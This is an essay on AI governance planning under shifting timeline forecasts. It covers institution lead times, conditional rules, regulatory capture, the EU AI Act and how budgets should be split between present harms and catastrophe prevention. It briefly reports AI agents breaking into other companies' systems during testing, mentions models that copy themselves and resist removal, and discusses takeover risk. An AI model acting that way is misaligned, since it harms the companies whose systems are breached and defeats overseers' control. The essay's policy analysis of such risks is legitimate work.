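When the median forecast moves from 2031 to 2038, the chance that an institution that takes seven years to build will be ready in time rises from 38 to 67 per cent. The chance for a treaty that takes 17 years quadruples. Longer timelines can therefore make slow institution-building more valuable, because a treaty that looked almost hopeless may become worth attempting.

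Longer timelines do not always make it safer to wait. With a median of 2031, delaying the two-year law by five years lowers its chance of being ready in time by 38 percentage points. With a median of 2038, the same delay lowers it by 22 points, so someone whose timeline has lengthened has more reason to leave quick laws until later. For the seven-year institution, the reduction barely changes, from 19 points to 17. For the treaty, it roughly doubles, from under 5 points to over 9, because with the shorter timeline the treaty would probably have been too late anyway.

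The model is crude. On Ord's forecast, the seven-year institution has about a 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, slightly higher than the model's 67 per cent. More importantly, the value of being ready depends on what the institution can do, and a weak treaty may prevent nothing even if it arrives early. A late institution can also still be of some use. One due in 2033 might have trained staff and useful contacts by 2030, even if it could not yet impose fines.

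Ord reaches a similar conclusion about slow projects in general. His example in the Forethought essay is a book, which takes about five years to have any real influence. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He also cites AI governance, which barely existed as a field when he first heard of it ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

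### Rules for the wrong technology

The strongest reason to build institutions late is that nobody yet knows what they will have to control. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

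The EU AI Act illustrates the dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use, so the Council and Parliament added a separate chapter for them before the Act passed. If the EU had finished in eighteen months, it might have had to start amending the law almost immediately.

Mistakes in a law can also survive an amendment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time. Companies with high-risk systems may have their own reasons to agree with her, but her complaint shows that delaying a law can be easier than correcting it.

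A policy that helps if transformative AI comes in 2028 might do harm if it comes in 2035, because more can change by then. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. He suggests that by 2035 the leading companies may be different, and American limits on selling advanced chips to China may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own industry.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours building general capacities, such as trained staff, secure places to test models, and channels for companies and their employees to report accidents. These are useful for many designs of AI, and some of them help with present harms in the meantime.

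The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what a standing inspectorate can do. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Syria agreed to join the treaty, and inspectors arrived within six weeks. By the following summer they had supervised the removal of all the chemicals Syria had declared. Nobody could have recruited and trained an inspectorate from nothing in that time. But Syria had not declared everything, and sarin was used again in 2017.

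AI is also harder to inspect than sarin, because AI models keep changing, while sarin has the same chemical structure it had in the 1930s. An institute's tests for 2026 models may reveal little about 2033 models, and staff who stop working with new models will soon fall behind. Maintaining general capacity therefore costs money every year, whether or not the danger is closer. That capacity also doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a dangerous project.

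### Rules that wait for a capability

A *conditional rule* deals with that lack of authority. The legislature passes it now, but it takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a law might require outside approval before a company releases any model that can copy itself to other computers and resist removal. The law costs companies little if no such model appears, and if one does, the government has already agreed on, drafted and passed the law, a process that took the EU more than three years.

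Conditional rules still take time to put into effect. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. If the capability that triggers a rule appears one year before the dangerous one, and the government starts hiring only then, a two-year process will finish a year late. Conditional rules therefore work best when staff are already in place or the trigger is set well below the level of capability people fear.

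Someone must also decide whether a model has reached the trigger, which can be difficult. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so if a law took effect when the pace doubled, the company could have argued in good faith that it did not yet apply. Regulators could use a simpler measure, such as the computing power used in training, but as methods improve, it may no longer indicate how dangerous a model is.

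Legislators may not like conditional rules much either. When they postponed the high-risk duties, they could have made them apply once the standards were ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. But the original dates were fixed too, and the EU moved them a few days before the main one arrived. A government under pressure could suspend a capability trigger just as easily, perhaps just before it took effect.

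### Capture

An institution may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which political scientists call *capture*. An institution that spends years waiting for a distant danger is especially vulnerable, because the companies deal with it every week while the public has little reason to watch it. If an institution is ready in 2033 and transformative AI arrives in 2045, companies will have had twelve years to influence it.

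The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has to work closely with the companies that develop them. The Commission describes private technical discussions with these companies as the office's first tool of choice for checking compliance. The discussions help officials learn, but they also make the office depend on what companies choose to tell it. This creates a risk of regulatory capture but isn't evidence that capture has happened, and the office has since made formal demands for information.

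Reporting channels help because they let employees and outside researchers tell the regulator what a company leaves out. Publishing test results and limiting how soon officials can take jobs in the industry would help too. None of these measures solves the problem of pay, because the people best able to test advanced models are the people AI companies most want to hire. If a fifth of a regulator's staff left each year, only about a fifth of the original team would remain after seven years. Training more people would keep the posts filled, but the companies would get much of the benefit.

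### Warnings that seem to fail

People who campaign for an institution usually have to argue that it is urgent, and may lose credibility if the danger does not appear. In 1976 the American government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, a few hundred people developed a paralysing illness that doctors linked to the vaccine, and the head of the responsible agency lost his job. The decision may still have been reasonable given what officials knew.

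Warnings about AI have the same problem. If there is a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within five years, someone who correctly warns of that chance will appear wrong four times out of five. Ord worries that by 2035 people working on catastrophic risk may have lost much of their influence because so many years have passed without the changes they described. He advises them to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if timelines turn out to be long.

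Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said AI companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not release it. She considers cyberattacks the main risk at present, but warns that terrorists might later use powerful models, and that someone might use them to develop biological weapons.

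Campaigners can protect themselves by giving probabilities instead of a single year, and by asking for institutions that do useful work every year. Conditional rules also help, since nobody has to claim that the danger is close. But newspapers prefer dates to probabilities, and a modest warning may not persuade a legislature to act. An institution that justifies its budget by its everyday work may gradually stop preparing for the catastrophe, particularly if no one outside notices.

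### Whether a law for present harms can stretch

If institutions built for present harms could later handle catastrophic risk, a planner could start with present harms and still be prepared for catastrophe. The EU's AI Act is an early test of this idea, since most of the uses it restricts have nothing to do with catastrophe. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists bans on social scoring and on guessing employees' emotions, and special rules for exam scoring, recruitment and credit. The test is imperfect because negotiators had already agreed to add general-purpose models to the Act by the time the Commission decided, in January 2024, to create the AI Office. DLA Piper (2025) dates the office's official start to August 2025, about eighteen months after that decision.

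For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not punish them for failing to comply. The office used the time to receive documents, discuss them with the companies and prepare for enforcement. In August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, request access to a model, require safety measures, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

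The Commission used the first of these powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the material they had used for training. The Commission thus used the same staff and the same kind of legal request for both an ordinary commercial dispute and a question about losing control of AI.

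The timing mattered because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If the EU had waited until 2026 to propose a law, then at the Act's pace it would have lacked the power to make such requests until 2031 or 2032.

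However, the Act began as a law about products, which may limit what the office can do. The break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers say the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond its reach. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The dispute will remain unsettled until the office tries to punish a company for something that happened in a test. Soares (2026) adds in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google has disclosed a similar incident, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems, so the issue is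 likely to come up again.

The office also has only about 125 staff for all its work. Benifei says this is nowhere near enough, and an analyst at Trinity College Dublin wants far more people with technical expertise. American export controls delayed the EU's testing of Claude Mythos by months, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. A legal right to request a model does little if another government can block access to it, and the threat of losing European customers may not deter a company that is still testing a model in private.

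The EU found it easier to extend its legal powers from present harms to advanced models than to extend its technical capacity. Britain has roughly the opposite arrangement. Its institute began by testing for extreme dangers but had no power to compel anyone. A government that starts with present harms could avoid the EU's difficulty by writing authority over testing into the original law and hiring technical staff before it needs them. Both are much easier in 2026 than during an emergency.

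## Setting the split and the conditions for changing it

A planner who knows which research and institutions must start early still has to decide how much money to spend on present harms and how much on preventing catastrophe. Suppose she has 100 units of her AI budget left after paying for measures that help with both. If she divides them by a stated rule, people who disagree with the split can see which of her assumptions they would change.

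### A budget of 100

The logarithmic model used earlier, in which the next dollar does *a*/*x* of good once a cause has received *x*, gives a simple rule. The planner should keep moving money to the side where the next dollar does more good, and stop when the two sides are equal. Call *a* the cause's weight, and write *h* for the weight of present harms and *c* for the weight of catastrophe prevention. Catastrophe prevention then gets

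100 × *c*/(*h* + *c*),

so each cause's share is proportional to its weight. With weights of 1.0 for present harms and 1.5 for catastrophe prevention, the split is 40/60. These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose forecasts of transformative AI move ten years later. A planner who cares about a catastrophe whenever it comes, but discounts the delay at 3 per cent a year, multiplies the catastrophe weight by 0.74. This lowers the weight to 1.11 and the catastrophe share to about 53 per cent. A planner who counts only the next five years adjusts the weight in proportion to the chance of arrival in that period. In the constant-chance model, moving the median from ten years away to twenty lowers that chance from 29 to 16 per cent, which reduces the weight to 0.83 and the share to about 45 per cent.

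Applying both reductions would cut the share to 38 but count the delay twice. A catastrophe within the next five years would hurt people just as soon as under the old forecast. The new forecast only makes it less likely, and the fall from 29 to 16 per cent already allows for that. A planner who uses both probabilities and discounting should multiply each future year's chance of arrival by that year's discount weight and add up the results. In the constant-chance model, this multiplies the catastrophe weight by 0.77 and gives a share of 54, close to the answer from discounting alone.

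The table shows the catastrophe share for much higher and lower weights, with present harms always at 1.0.

| Catastrophe weight | Share before the delay | Delay discounted at 3 per cent | Only the next five years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 53 | 45 |
| 15 | 94 | 92 | 89 |
| 150 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The delay matters most to people who already thought the two causes were about equally important. Someone who starts by giving catastrophe 15 times the weight of present harms would shift only 2 to 5 percentage points of the split. A planner who starts at 1.5 times and discounts at 3 per cent a year would need a delay of about 112 years to cut catastrophe's share to 5 per cent.

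Moderate mistakes also do little damage in this model. If the right share for catastrophe is 60 per cent and the planner spends 53, she does as much good as if she had divided the money perfectly but lost 1 per cent of the budget. Spending 45 per cent is like losing 4 per cent of the budget. But spending only 10 per cent is like losing more than half of it, because she gives up the most useful work on catastrophe to pay for the least useful work on present harms.

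### When the whole budget goes to one side

The split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are linear, meaning that each dollar does as much good as the one before, the whole budget should go to the cause with the higher weight. At 1.5 to 1.0, that is catastrophe prevention, and it remains so when discounting for the ten-year delay lowers its weight to 1.11. If only the next five years count, its weight falls to 0.83 and all 100 points move to present harms. Under logarithmic returns, the same fall from 1.5 to 0.83 would move 15 points.

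Small donors face nearly linear returns, because the logarithmic model applies to total spending on a cause. If other people already spend 1,000 on each side, an extra 100 hardly changes what the next dollar is worth, so the donor does best to give it all to one side. She can reasonably switch completely when her estimate changes enough to favor the other side. A government or a large foundation usually can't, because its spending makes up much of the total.

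Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicts logarithmic returns in any area that contains many unrelated problems, and cites evidence including data on drug approvals and the history of research. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, though perhaps mostly for convenience. For GiveWell, which recommends charities in poor countries, it assumed that returns diminish more slowly. The number η, which the Ramsey rule uses for extra consumption, can also describe how quickly returns to spending diminish. The value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*x*^η, where *x* is the amount already spent, so η is 0 for linear returns and 1 for logarithmic ones. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for GiveWell, so doubling the spending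 lowers the value of the next dollar by 23 per cent, rather than by half as it would with logarithmic returns.

| How quickly returns diminish | Share before the delay | Delay discounted at 3 per cent | Only the next five years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Slowly (η = 0.375) | 75 | 57 | 38 |
| Logarithmically (η = 1) | 60 | 53 | 45 |
| Faster (η = 2) | 55 | 51 | 48 |

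People who study philanthropy disagree about which row is closest. Dickens (2016) argues in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* that returns to even the most promising causes diminish too slowly to justify spreading money widely, so large foundations should concentrate on a few. An Open Philanthropy employee commenting on *Against much financial risk tolerance* rejects the opposite suggestion, that returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Neither was writing about AI in particular, and the rate at which returns to AI safety diminish may have changed as the field's funding grew.

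A complete switch to present harms is therefore justified only if returns are close to linear or the weight on catastrophe is close to zero. Someone may have good grounds for believing either, but a forecast that AI will arrive later is not a reason to believe either.

### Dividing the catastrophe share by arrival date

The money for catastrophe prevention has to cover several possible arrival dates for transformative AI. Some projects help only if it comes soon, and others only if it comes late. A planner has to weigh both the probability of each date and the *leverage* of work for that date, meaning how much a unit of work improves the outcome if transformative AI arrives then.

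Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates the risk of an AI takeover from the value of the future if no takeover happens. Reducing the risk by one percentage point does less good if people would then lose most of the future's value in some other way, for instance because a handful of them seized power. So the benefit of work to prevent a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without one. Other work could make that future better, and its benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

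The note's two authors each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities. The table gives one author's estimates, then the other's final result.

| Assuming no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
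| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| All four, according to the other author | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

On these figures, one author values the future 29 per cent more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027, and the other values it 54 per cent more. These estimates are fairly close, even though one author thinks a very good future is about four times as likely as the other does. The future is worth less if automation comes in 2045 than in 2035. Forethought calculates that the 2035 future is worth up to 93 per cent more, but it multiplies the four probabilities for 2045 to get 14 per cent. Their product is actually nearly 16 per cent, which would make the difference about 75 per cent.

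According to the note, the 2027 figure is low mainly because very fast progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The 2045 figure is low mainly because China would be more likely to lead by then, and both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 per cent if China comes to dominate.

Suppose a researcher thinks AI research is equally likely to be automated in 2027 or 2035, and she could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if it happens in 2035. She should concentrate on 2027 only if she could lower the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and officials who can start at once may well be able to do that. Funders probably can't, because organisations cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, whereas by 2035 there may be many more staff to pay and AI researchers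 to hire. For people trying to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively recommends concentrating on dates around 2045, because the chance of avoiding one should be higher by then.

The authors have limited confidence in these numbers. They had expected later dates to produce better futures, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They value the method more than the result. That seems right, since several of the probabilities are guesses backed by little or no calculation, and the China figures alone could change the order.

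### Weighting decisions by leverage

Multiplier's newsletter post *Timelines to what?* starts from the dates when people will make the most important decisions about AI. These decisions are spread over the years before and after any technical milestone. The post cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15 per cent of the decisions' total importance before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036, although his forecasts imply roughly an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

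The post then multiplies each period's importance by an estimate of leverage. It gives work aimed at the years before 2029 three times the leverage of work aimed at 2029 to 2036, because fewer people will have had time to help and it is easier to tell which companies and politicians will matter. Work aimed at the years after 2036 gets a third of the leverage of work aimed at 2029 to 2036. Dividing each product by the sum of all three, 103.3, gives the final shares.

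| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

If work for each period has logarithmic returns, a planner with 60 to spend on catastrophe prevention would put about 26 toward work for the years before 2029 and about 8 toward work for the years after 2036.

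The post's example is a student who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective each year afterwards, until the end of 2036. On decision importance alone, working straight away is worth 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and taking the degree is worth 63 (1.4 × 45), so she should study. With the leverage weights, working is worth 87 and the degree 61, so she should start work.

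Most of that reversal comes from the leverage figures, which are the weakest part of the calculation. The author adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be "totally wrong". With weights of 2 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 0.33, the share for the years before 2029 falls from 44 to 32 per cent. The survey also predates the rapid growth in safety funding, so early dates may now be less neglected than its respondents thought.

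### Why the two point to different dates

Forethought and Multiplier disagree mostly about money. Both favour early dates for an experienced person who can start now, and her time is the kind of resource Multiplier covers. Forethought treats money separately because a grant made in 2026 can sit unspent until there are people to hire. Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which pushes its estimates towards 2035, while Multiplier's leverage weights cover only how neglected and tractable the work is.

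A planner can use both Multiplier and Forethought's advice to funders. Money that pays researchers already in post works like labour, so she can divide it roughly as Multiplier does. Forethought's advice applies to money that would have to create new organisations, so more of that money should go to projects for the mid-2030s. People working on the risk of coups or the concentration of power might plan for even later years.

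She should also look at what others are funding, since her aim is a good overall split across all funders. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against AI arriving early. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake by neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field. A ministry and a specialist foundation could therefore share a forecast and still be right to prepare for different arrival dates.

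### What each reversal would have cost

AI timeline forecasts changed direction often enough in 2025 and 2026 to test a policy of following them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that rapidly improves itself had moved from 2027, where it stood when the project began, to 2028. On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

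| Change in forecasts | What a planner who followed it might have done | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Later, during 2025 | Closed safety teams to pay for work on present harms | Forecasts moved back within months, and experienced staff are hard to rehire |
| Earlier, April 2026 | Closed the new present-harms programmes to rebuild the teams | Programmes ended before anyone could tell whether they worked, and their users lost help |
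| Earlier, November 2026 | Dropped everything that pays off after 2027 | If the forecast is wrong, treaties and theory that need many stages lose years they cannot recover |

Metaculus's medians for general AI allow a rough estimate of what changing the split costs. A planner who set the catastrophe weight at 1.5 in February 2025, and then changed it in proportion to the five-year chance that the constant-chance model derives from each median, would have cut her catastrophe share from 60 to 55 by August 2025, kept it there until June 2026 and raised it to 64 by the autumn. If a tenth of any money she moves goes on redundancy, recruitment and abandoned work, these changes would have cost about 1.4. Leaving the share at 60 would have cost the equivalent of about 0.6 a year while 55 was right and about 0.3 a year once 64 was right, so she would have done slightly better so far by leaving it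 alone. A planner who moved all 60 to present harms in August 2025 and later moved 64 back would have lost about 12.

### Review rules

The planner can avoid most of this waste by writing down, before the next surprising forecast, what will make her change the split. Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* supports regular reviews. In its economic model of decisions in a changing environment, predicting the near future may matter much more than predicting the distant future if people can adjust their plans, even when adjusting is expensive.

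Her rules should specify which evidence counts. A forecast can change because the world has changed or because the forecaster has changed the method, and only new evidence about the world should be enough by itself for her to move money. The lengthening of December 2025 came largely from a new model in which AI sped up research less before it fully automated coding. In November 2026, METR's findings about Anthropic suggested a larger speed-up than in that model. The April change had both kinds of cause. Newly tested models had done well, but the AI Futures Project also switched to a new version of METR's tests, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must manage from three years to one.

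Agreement between several methods is weaker evidence than it seems if one team chose all the assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which made the group somewhat more confident, but three months later it made its largest revision of the year. The speed-up method shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, giving a date of about May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as the group estimated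 from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.

The planner should also consider forecasters' past accuracy. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who had read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate after 18 months of it, so the planner should not leave the decision to the companies. A sensible rule is to require a benchmark series and a record of ordinary work, such as the task data that OpenAI publishes, to point the same way before changing the split.

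The change should also be large enough to matter. If the median moves from ten years away to twelve, the five-year chance falls from 29 to 25 per cent and the catastrophe share from 60 to 56, which is hardly worth a reorganisation. The planner might act only when her estimate of the five-year chance changes by at least a third. A fall of a third would move the share from 60 to 50 per cent, and waiting until then never costs her more than about 2 per cent of the budget a year.

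Then she has to decide how long a change in forecasts must last before she acts on it. Requiring six months would have screened out the AI Futures Project's December forecast, which it revised after three months, but not Metaculus's shift to later dates, which lasted most of a year. Six months is also a long time to wait if the new forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in the following year. It makes sense to let a forecast of later dates stand for two reviews before cutting safety work, and to respond to a forecast of earlier dates at once with steps that are easy to undo.

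How easily a step can be undone depends mostly on the people involved. The planner can redirect money in a reserve next year, but an experienced research team or a group of officials who have spent five years negotiating may never re-form once disbanded. A service for victims of abuse loses their trust if it keeps closing and reopening. The planner could commit 80 of the 100 for several years, including the small seed programmes that keep later choices open, and reallocate only the other 20 at reviews.

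These rules would have produced a limited response to the forecasts of November 2026. The change was easily large enough, but the evidence was mixed. METR says that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Naam's data on real tasks pointed the other way. *Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay published that month, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. It argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should the technology come later. On that evidence, the planner could spend part of her reserve on work that would help in 2027, such as ways to check research done by AI. She would leave the other 80 alone and look again in three months, when OpenAI will have published more of its monthly figures.
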